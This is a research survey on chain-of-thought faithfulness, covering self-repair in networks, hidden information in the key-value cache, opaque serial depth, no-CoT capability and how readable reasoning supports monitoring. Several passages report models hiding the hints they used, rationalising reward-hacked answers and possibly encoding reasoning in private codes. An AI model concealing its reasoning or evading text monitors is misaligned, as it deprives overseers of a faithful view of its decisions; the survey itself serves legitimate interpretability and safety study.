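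Barez and colleagues also classify this case as a rationalisation, but they present "4/5 → 0.8" as part of what Claude wrote. In the original study, "4/5 → 0.8" is the researchers' label for a group of internal features. If Claude had written out that division, a reader could have seen that it was working backwards.

Claude's text was misleading even though the computation was simple enough to report. The main route from 4 to 0.8 needs only one division, and Claude could have written, "You got 4, so the cosine would have to be 0.8." This case also counts against a common explanation, given by Pan and colleagues, that unfaithful reasoning comes from a mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text.

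### Backup pathways

Deleting a pathway or a written step can leave the answer unchanged because something else makes up for the loss, as backup heads do.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. Then they deleted one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with output from other prompts, and measured the remaining layers again.

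In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the deletion than before. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the deletion had weakened that answer. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

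Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they deleted single attention heads in several families of models. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2. Other parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, and a researcher who measured only the 0.2 drop would underestimate what the head did in the intact model. The amount of repair varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it was larger than the loss, so the right token scored higher without the head.

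Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a second pathway. The network rescales the residual stream before it makes a prediction, and deleting a head often shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the repair. The effect can be especially strong when researchers set a head's output to zero, as the 2026 study of sequential patching did, so results from zeroing need some caution.

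Backup heads are also hard to find with single deletions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already identified three main heads for a task and eight backups. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting each one from the intact model placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Deleting the main heads first and ranking the remaining heads by how much their contribution grew raised the figure to 94%.

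Reading what a component writes can also mislead, because a head that writes the right word may contribute less to the final output than its activity suggests. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer has just added, even in ordinary forward passes with nothing deleted. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the study did not report on Llama-2, so it is unclear how much it affects Dutta and colleagues' head counts.

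The same problem arises when researchers delete written steps. Suppose someone removed "Impus is jompus" from the model's reasoning in the Stella puzzle. Four heads would lose their source, but another four were already reading the same fact from the question, and other heads might become more active. The model could easily still write that Stella is a jompus. The deleted sentence would then look irrelevant by Barez and colleagues' criterion of causal relevance, even though the model read from it in the original run.

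An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the step on that question, but the model may still have used it. Measuring the answer's probability would help, since compensation is usually incomplete and the probability may fall even when the answer stays the same. Researchers can also remove several sources of a fact together, as Dalton did by hiding both statements that gave a carry. If the answer stays the same with every known source removed, it is more likely that the model never needed the step.

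## Whether written steps report the computation or are part of it

Written reasoning can change the rest of a model's computation because later forward passes take the text as input, whereas a weather report doesn't change the weather. When Olmo writes "carry 1", those words can change the next digit, whether or not they describe an earlier calculation. Premise 4 of the argument for lossiness is that the text is about the computation. If the text is instead part of the computation, "lossy report" may be the wrong name for it.

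### Text as state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, set out this rival view in detail. They treat the model as a function M that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more. If S_0 is the user's prompt and S_k is the sequence after k steps, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Each call to M does a limited amount of work, and the growing sequence links the calls. Levy and colleagues therefore call the sequence the state of the computation.

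One analogy compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, often after mental steps they don't record, and might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misinterpret it.

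The Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, make the analogy more exact. To get the next number, we multiply the earlier ones in pairs, working inwards from both ends of the list, and add up the products. The sixth is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A program that writes one number per call needs the first five to compute the sixth. But we wouldn't normally call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, since it contains neither the rule nor any of the products. The program could also leave out some results. If it computed two numbers per call and wrote only the second, its output would be 1, 5, 42.

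The written numbers also need not be the values the program uses. A program could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still arrive at 42, but a reader who took the written numbers literally would be wrong about every value.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a state has to contain what the next call needs, and that different computations can lead to the same state. The second point makes a text lossy, so they agree that it leaves things out, but they don't think its purpose is to describe the computation. On their view, calling it a lossy report is like calling a shopping list an incomplete account of how someone planned a meal.

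But their example also shows that a reader can learn something true about the past from a state. In the plain version, each number is the actual result of one call, so the list gives the results but omits the method. Only the shifted version is misleading. The framework can't determine which version written reasoning resembles, because that is an empirical question. The studies Levy and colleagues cite found unfaithful text in particular cases. That doesn't establish that the text is always unfaithful, though Levy and colleagues treat it as settled that the text is not a faithful explanation.

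### What the cache carries between tokens

Levy and colleagues also claim that only the tokens carry information from one call to the next. In practice, a key-value cache stores the keys and values that the attention heads computed at every earlier position, and the model reads this cache for every new token (*Hold Onto That Thought*, 2025). Levy and colleagues reply that the cache only saves time, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

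They are right that the cache can be recomputed from the text. The keys and values at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so if we deleted the cache and ran the model on the same text again, we would get the same vectors, apart from rounding errors.

Later steps can also use results that were never written down. Suppose a model is answering the question about three buses and 130 pupils, and while writing the word "about" it works out at layer 12 that there are 43 pupils per bus. At the next token, attention in layer 13 or above can fetch the 43 from the cache, although the text never mentions it. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" could reach later words in the same way. The tokens are the only carrier in the sense that they determine everything in the cache, so someone with the model's weights could recover the 43 by running the model on them again, but someone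 with only the text could not.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how much information the cache can carry beyond the words. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removed the block, so later tokens could attend only to the prompt, the summaries and the current block. But the model had computed the cached vectors for each summary while it could still read the block.

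In one experiment, the researchers kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their vectors without the blocks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The cached vectors evidently held useful information that was missing from the text of the summaries. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had not been trained with recomputed vectors.

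In another experiment, they hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained probes to read it from the cached vectors of the summaries. The passcode did not appear in the block's summary, but the probes got 65% of the digits right for the 8B model and 71% for a 32B model, compared with 10% by chance. They still got 27% and 23% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was removed. The probes did no better than chance on a summary written before the block. The passcode was irrelevant to the problem, so this shows that unwritten information persists, but not that the model uses it.

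Ordinary models keep the whole text, so the recomputation argument still holds for them. But when computing later tokens, they can use both the words and any other information in the cached vectors.

### When a task needs the text

Only higher layers can read a cached result, so the result can't return to the bottom of the stack unless the model writes it as text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

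The externalized reasoning property is the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use written reasoning as working memory, and that humans can understand this reasoning by default. The first part follows from the architecture. The second part is an empirical claim about current models, which learned from human text and tend to use words as people do.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. Even when the model needs the text, other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network, so they don't claim that the text is complete.

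Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make a similar case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they showed that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are hard enough, which forces models to reveal their reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) says such studies find cases where the written steps are necessary by making tasks harder and by cutting or altering the steps. It cautions that a model that relies on its text may also rely on other things, and may not write down all the relevant computation.

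In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) turn the claim about necessity into a theorem. A forward pass has a fixed depth, so it can perform only what they call a shallow computation. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach. If we replace a model's written reasoning with filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, the model can't score above the ceiling, however it was trained.

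The researchers tested this on a problem in which a model applies a series of rotations to an object and then names which of 60 orientations it ends in. The order matters, so each rotation has to act on the result of the one before. For long enough series, the accuracy ceiling is practically the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for series of up to 128 rotations. When they replaced the written orientations with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

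They also tried competition and high-school mathematics, for which the ceiling is unknown. They let open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their reasoning, then replaced the reasoning with filler and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the text.

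The sentence result suggests that by the end of its reasoning, a model mostly has to find the sentence that states the answer. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on one set of competition problems, the model got 33% right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. These experiments show that the answer reaches the model's final step through the text, but they are weaker evidence about whether the earlier written steps produced it. The theorem covers those earlier steps, but only on tasks that no shallow computation can solve, and a single competition problem may not be such a task.

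The theorem also doesn't require the text to be faithful or readable. A model could write in a private code and still satisfy it, as the shifted Catalan program does. If a task requires the text, the text must be working state, but we need other evidence to show that it also reports the computation.

### How often a written error reaches the answer

We can test whether a model uses a written step by putting a mistake in it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* ran a version of this test on a large scale to see whether the mistake's effect depends on task difficulty. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For arithmetic, they changed a number or an operation. For other questions, they inserted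 a false claim, such as one that ruled out the correct option.

The model could ignore the error, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. This table gives the share of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
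| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the tasks they found harder. The DeepSeek model followed errors much less often than either on the multiple-choice and hard reasoning questions. The researchers attribute this to training that encourages it to check its work. Its figures come from a smaller sample of longer solutions, so they are not directly comparable with those of the other two models.

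The kind of error could have caused the difference, because the school maths questions mostly had altered numbers and the others had false claims. The researchers tested this by putting false claims into Gemma's school maths solutions, and the error rate was still only 6.5%. Altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. The pattern also appeared within the multiple-choice questions, which all had the same format. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a subject called global facts.

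The researchers attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and 0.8% to the kind of error. This probably overstates the role of difficulty, because they measured it mainly by which set of questions an item came from, so any other difference between the sets counts as difficulty. The kind of error also mattered a great deal on the harder arithmetic problems, where false claims led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

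Human annotators confirmed the order of the three tasks but found smaller differences. In a random sample, they judged that the error had spread in 24% of hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels, and in 15% of multiple-choice cases and 0% of school maths cases. The split between ignoring an error and correcting it was much less reliable. The share of recoveries labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the labelling model's instructions.

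When an error in a written step carries through to the answer, the text has clearly influenced the answer. A recovery from the error is harder to interpret, because the model may have recomputed the step from the question this time even if it used the written step in its original solution.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty without planting errors. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, probes could read the final answer from the model's activity well before the text indicated it, and the model could often give that answer if asked at that point. On harder tasks, the answer appeared in the probes and the text at about the same time. Dalton warns against treating the early signal as a decision, because a probe may find the eventual answer when the model doesn't yet favour it, or when later computation could still change it.

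### Errors that disappear without comment

Models sometimes write an error and then continue as if they had written the correct value. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, later adds 13 to the other two sides, and never mentions the change. Following the written steps literally would not produce the model's answer, so Barez and colleagues infer that the answer came partly from unwritten computation.

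They say that such errors are frequent in multi-step mathematics, citing *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). The version published in 2026 gives much weaker support for this claim. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections in five models' solutions to mathematics and physics problems. Their automatic check flagged 0% to 2.14% of the correct answers, depending on the model and the problems. They list these as negative results because they found no evidence of silent correction beyond cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training.

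A model that had memorised the answer could recover from a bad step by recalling that answer, and its text would be closer to a rationalisation than a lossy report. But the researchers' direct evidence of memorisation comes from a few university competition problems, not from the problems on which they found the corrections.

Their examples also don't require much hidden computation. In one, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o calls the number in the basket y and writes the incorrect equation y = 2 × y. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 and goes on to the correct answer. The text contains the correct calculation and omits only a statement that the earlier equation was wrong.

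In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied recovery more systematically by planting wrong numbers in solutions to word problems. They checked by hand whether the model acknowledged the error in its continuation. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number also appeared earlier in the text. It recovered less often when the error was in a newly calculated number, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice.

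This pattern fits the view of text as working state. A model can attend to the question and all the earlier steps, so a wrong line is only one of its sources. If the correct number appears elsewhere in the text, the model can copy it, but if the error is repeated, more of the text supports the wrong number. Silent recovery therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its text, since it may have ignored one line and used another.

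GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. GPT-4's written steps acknowledged more of the large errors, but the other two models mostly recovered from them without any acknowledgment in the text. Whether the text acknowledges an error seems to depend on something other than whether the model can recover from it.

A model's internal activity may also contain information about errors that the model doesn't fix. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from this activity whether a solution was correct. The probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used only the text scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, nearly as high as the 4.87 for correct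 ones. However, the researchers failed to correct errors by changing the activity or by using the probe to choose between solutions, and there is no evidence yet that the information missing from the text produces silent corrections.

### When a state is also a report

Levy and colleagues doubt that the same text can both hold the information a model needs for its next step and explain the computation clearly to a person. The model may encode that information in a form people can't understand. They argue that the text is faithful only if the information the model encodes in it is identical to the information a person gets from reading it.

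That is a demanding standard, and a lossy report doesn't have to meet it. Consider the line "three 50s are 150" in the bus example. It is both state and a lossy report if three things are true:

- **Use.** Later passes read the 150 and the answer depends on it.
- **Shared meaning.** Those passes treat it as the number 150, as a reader would.
- **Origin.** The model got the 150 by multiplying 3 by 50, as the line says.

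The test for working state, changing the 150 to 120, checks the first two conditions together. If the answer switches to "no", that would suggest that the model uses the number in its ordinary sense. If the answer stays the same, the model may not be using the line, or it may have another source for the answer. An unrelated change would suggest that the model uses the number in some other sense.

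A private code is also harder to hide than the Catalan example suggests. The ordinary rule gives 1,002 as the next number after 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, but the program writes 52, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would notice that something was wrong. To escape notice, a code would have to make sense at face value while carrying its hidden meaning. Numbers are easy to check, but a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" is hard to check, and Levy and colleagues suggest that it too could stand for something else.

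*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes between the meaning of the written words, the sequence of internal states, and the extra computation that writing allows. If a model does better when it writes, any of the three could be responsible, which is another reason to test for shared meaning.

Testing the third condition, origin, requires evidence from inside the network. Claude's cosine of 0.8 could meet the first two conditions, since the next step multiplied it by 5. It fails the third because Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Tests that only change the text, including the one in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, can't detect this because they measure how the text affects the answer, not how the computation produced the text.

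Besides meeting all three conditions, faithfulness requires that nothing important enough to decide the answer bypasses the text. The pupils-per-bus calculation could do so by passing through the cache and deciding the answer in a case where the two methods disagree.

The conditions suggest a better version of premise 4, in which the text describes a computation that it is also part of. The model doesn't have to finish that computation before it starts writing. Every token is the result of a forward pass, so a line of text can report the result of the passes that produced it and then serve as input to later ones. The line "6 + 7 + carry 1 = 14" does both if the model really gets the 14 from those three numbers. The text leaves out the work inside each pass and anything that travels only through the cache.

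Rewarding only correct final answers supports the first condition but does nothing directly for the other two. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may still favour those two, because a model that has learned to continue ordinary text would need extra computation to use a code. But Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English, so more outcome-based training could weaken the link between what the text does and what it appears to mean.

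## How much a model can work out between written tokens

The more a model can work out between one token and the next, the more its text can leave out. This amount depends on the task, because the number of layers limits steps that need earlier results far more tightly than steps that can run in parallel.

A step that needs the result of the previous one can take several layers. When the Llama models add, the sum appears about three layers after the numbers arrive, so a 32-layer model probably has room for far fewer than 32 such additions in a row.

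### Tasks that split and tasks that form a chain

Suppose eight lamps are each on or off, and a model has to say whether an odd number of them are on. It can pair the lamps and check all four pairs at the same time, then combine the four results into two, and the two into one. This takes seven small steps but only three rounds. With 1,024 lamps, it would take 1,023 steps but only ten rounds.

Suppose each of several numbered boxes holds a slip with the number of another box. The model has to start at box 3 and follow the slips eight times. It can't know which box comes second until it has read the first slip, so the obvious method takes eight steps, one after another.

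A wide enough network could still take a shortcut by first building a table of where two moves lead from every box. Combining the table with itself shows where four moves lead, and repeating the step gives eight. This takes three rounds instead of eight, although most of the work is on boxes outside the chain. If the model then presented an ordered list of the eight boxes as its method, the list would be correct but still a rationalisation, because the model never followed the chain box by box.

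Not every chain seems to have a shortcut like this. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that, if widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that computers can solve efficiently have no shallow parallel solution. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions with uncertain results.

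### What written tokens add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve when its number of components grows no faster than some power of the input length. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives two examples of problems thought to lie outside this class: checking whether a path connects two points in a network, and carrying out a long series of permutations, which resembles the rotation task that He and colleagues used. A model that writes enough intermediate tokens can solve such problems, because each token is fed back in at the first layer.

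The proof assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, and it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. A particular model may still solve every case up to some length without writing anything. The theory doesn't give that length for a real model.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare written reasoning with latent thought, in which a network's internal vectors are fed back into it. They treat a task as a graph of small computations, whose size is the number of computations and whose depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent ones. They show that a model can solve the task with a number of written steps proportional to the size, while latent thought needs only as many loops as the depth. For the eight lamps, the size is about seven and the depth is three.

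They also show that writing may add no computational power if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, since the model stays within TC⁰. Under standard assumptions, the same number of loops takes it beyond TC⁰. Writing has a different advantage, because sampling tokens at random lets a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems that deterministic latent thought can't handle.

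These proofs allow a different network for each input length, and the latent-thought network can grow with the task. They show that suitable networks exist, but training might never find them.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder version of the lamp problem, in which the model has to discover which lamps count. Models trained by the usual methods can't learn this from a reasonable number of examples that give only the answers. Huang and colleagues started with text that included all the intermediate results, then blanked them out one level at a time. With eight relevant lamps, the text shows seven results in the first stage, three in the second and only the answer in the third. The researchers proved that a three-layer model trained this way can answer in one forward pass, with each layer computing one level.

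The model in this example is much simpler than a real transformer, with one attention head per layer and a fixed function in place of a trained MLP. Still, it shows how a model can keep computing steps that have disappeared from the text. The blanks help by giving the model extra positions to work in.

### The longest hidden chain

Layers are a rough unit of depth, since one kind of layer may perform more steps in sequence than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a finer measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. They break the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Multiplying many pairs at once adds 1 to the depth. Adding four numbers adds 2, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

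For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a longer text gives the model much more room for parallel work but hardly any more depth. The true depth could be lower, because there may be a shallower way to do the same computation, and the model doesn't have to use all of it.

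Other architectures allow longer hidden chains. A recurrent network passes information from each token to the next within the same layer, so its hidden depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If a model also has a lasting memory that people can't read, its hidden chains have no length limit.

A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces text by refining it over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can. Similarly, if a model wrote its reasoning in a private code, its opaque depth would rise without any change to the network, because the hidden chain would continue through the text.

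### Meaningless tokens

Extra tokens add far more width than depth, so even meaningless ones should help with parallel work. Pfau and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a problem called 3SUM, in which the model gets several pairs of digits and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in both positions, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is "True" because the last three give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and 10 counts as zero when the carry is dropped.

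One way to find three inputs that sum to zero is to write out the sum of every pair of inputs and look for a third that cancels it. The researchers replaced those written sums with dots. In principle, the model can use each dot's position to add one pair in one layer and look for the third input in the next. No dot depends on another dot's result, and the final position can read all the results.

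A small four-layer model solved all the problems when it used dots. Without dots, it did badly on the harder problems, even after training for five times as many steps. The gap grew with the number of inputs, up to 12, the most the researchers tested.

The model was hard to train. It learned to use the dots effectively when its training also included written solutions made up of independent sums, but not when later steps in those solutions depended on earlier results. This fits the theory, since a dot can't carry an earlier result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues note that even a very large number of dots would leave a transformer within TC⁰.

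Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions. Pfau and colleagues warned that this might not hold for larger models. (According to Huang and colleagues, London and Kanade have since proved that pause tokens, a similar kind of filler, can increase what a transformer can compute.)

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September 2026, does score higher on some tasks when a sequence of counting numbers is added to the question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested this by having the model answer immediately, with and without the numbers. On competition mathematics, it scored 77.1% without them. Counting to 100 raised the score by 9.5 percentage points and counting to 500 raised it by 12.4, but counting to 1,000 gave no further gain. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was at most 3.7 points,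 and on a test of numerical strategy, counting to 10 lowered the score by 14.2 points.

The numbers contained no information about the mathematics problems, so Astra probably used the extra positions for computation that the written sequence didn't reveal. The test doesn't show what Astra computed there, and the lower strategy scores suggest that filler can also reduce performance.

### Answering without written reasoning

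No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it must answer without written reasoning. The same researchers measured it for Astra with 37 benchmarks, instructing the model to give its final answer as its very first token. These are some of the scores, alongside earlier ones for GPT-5.5:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School maths problems | 84% | 97% |
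| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The two models received different instructions, which may explain some of the gap. The lookup task is the most similar to the chain of boxes, and Astra solved it perfectly with up to ten lookups. This is consistent with the depth limit, because a large model's layers could fit ten steps one after another, and the shortcut with tables would need only about four rounds.

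The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The estimate was three minutes for GPT-5.5 and initially two and a half hours for Astra. The Astra figure was unreliable because the model scored almost perfectly on ten of the benchmarks. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes.

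Much of that figure comes from the assumption. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate is still above an hour. On the 16 real benchmarks that gave a usable estimate on their own, the median was only two to three minutes, though this leaves out the tasks that Astra did best on. The gains on individual tasks are better evidence than the overall horizon. The time a person takes is also a poor guide to serial depth, because people can spend half an hour on something that a network recalls from memory or does in parallel.

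In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI on November 10, 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues examined what a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes when it does. They used both as indirect measures of how easily people can monitor a model by reading its text. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

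Reasoning without a written chain of thought improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model before later training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text.

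Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then at least 45%.

Better next-token prediction plausibly goes with better silent reasoning, because to predict the number after "the total is", a model has to add up the figures before it writes the next token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and capability without chain of thought. The correlation can't show how much of the gain in capability comes from better prediction, since newer models also differ from older ones in other ways.

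### Using the layers more than once

In October 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each token. It said Astra uses recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model can run through the same layers two or more times before writing a token. A model that loops through 100 layers twice might reason almost as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory.

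Statements by OpenAI staff support the general claim but suggest that the change was modest. Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the November study, said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Other details are less certain. In September, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the architecture as a matter of rumour.

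It is also unclear how much the loops contribute to what Astra can do without writing. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model solved a task half the time, Astra would solve it about 90% of the time. But Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to greater intelligence, not the architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. His explanation could fit with the November study's finding that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, if the loops made only a small difference in Astra. The best test would be to compare models that are identical except for the loops.

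A fixed number of loops raises the depth limit but doesn't remove it. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a design that could remove it. Suppose a model makes ten loops per token but saves memory by keeping only five cache slots, so the result of loop 6 overwrites that of loop 1. The next token could then read the result of loop 6 during its own first loop and continue from there. The hidden chain of computation could get longer with every token, even if the tokens were only filler. This is a possible design, not a description of Astra.

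### When the text has to contain the steps

An ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results if a task needs more dependent steps than it can do in one forward pass, unless it has memorised the answer or can use a shortcut. But it doesn't have to write every step. Suppose a task takes 60 dependent steps and the model can do six per pass. It has to write at least ten results, counting the answer, and each result may take more than one token. A deeper model that can do twelve steps per pass needs to write only five results, so its text can omit the other 55 steps.

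According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a more capable model that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

If the task splits into independent parts, or the chain of steps is short enough, the model can get the same answer without writing any of the steps. It may still write them because it learned from text in which people did. Dhoot reports a pattern like this in eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, without needing to write about them, but when using a hint took real computation, they wrote the computation out.

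Models differ in how much they can work out without writing. GPT-5.5 failed more than a third of the lookup problems when it couldn't write, so it probably needed to write down intermediate results for some of them. Astra solved all the problems without writing, so its text on the same problems could omit every lookup.

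## Measuring what written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, cite a factor that had no influence on it, or include steps that made no difference to it. The text alone doesn't reveal these faults, so researchers have to control what goes into the model or look at its internal activity.

### Planting a cause

Hint tests plant one of the causes of a model's answer, which is the simplest way to know a cause in advance. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such a test on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The hints in its multiple-choice questions included a professor's opinion and fake metadata containing an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over the types of hint. For a group of more worrying hints, including one in which the model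 was told it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Naming a hint takes only a few tokens, and the reasoning that left it out was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain these omissions. Training Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems at first increased how often it mentioned the hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

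In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model sees a hint that fish increases cancer risk and argues at length for that answer. The test scores this rationalisation the same as simply leaving out the hint.

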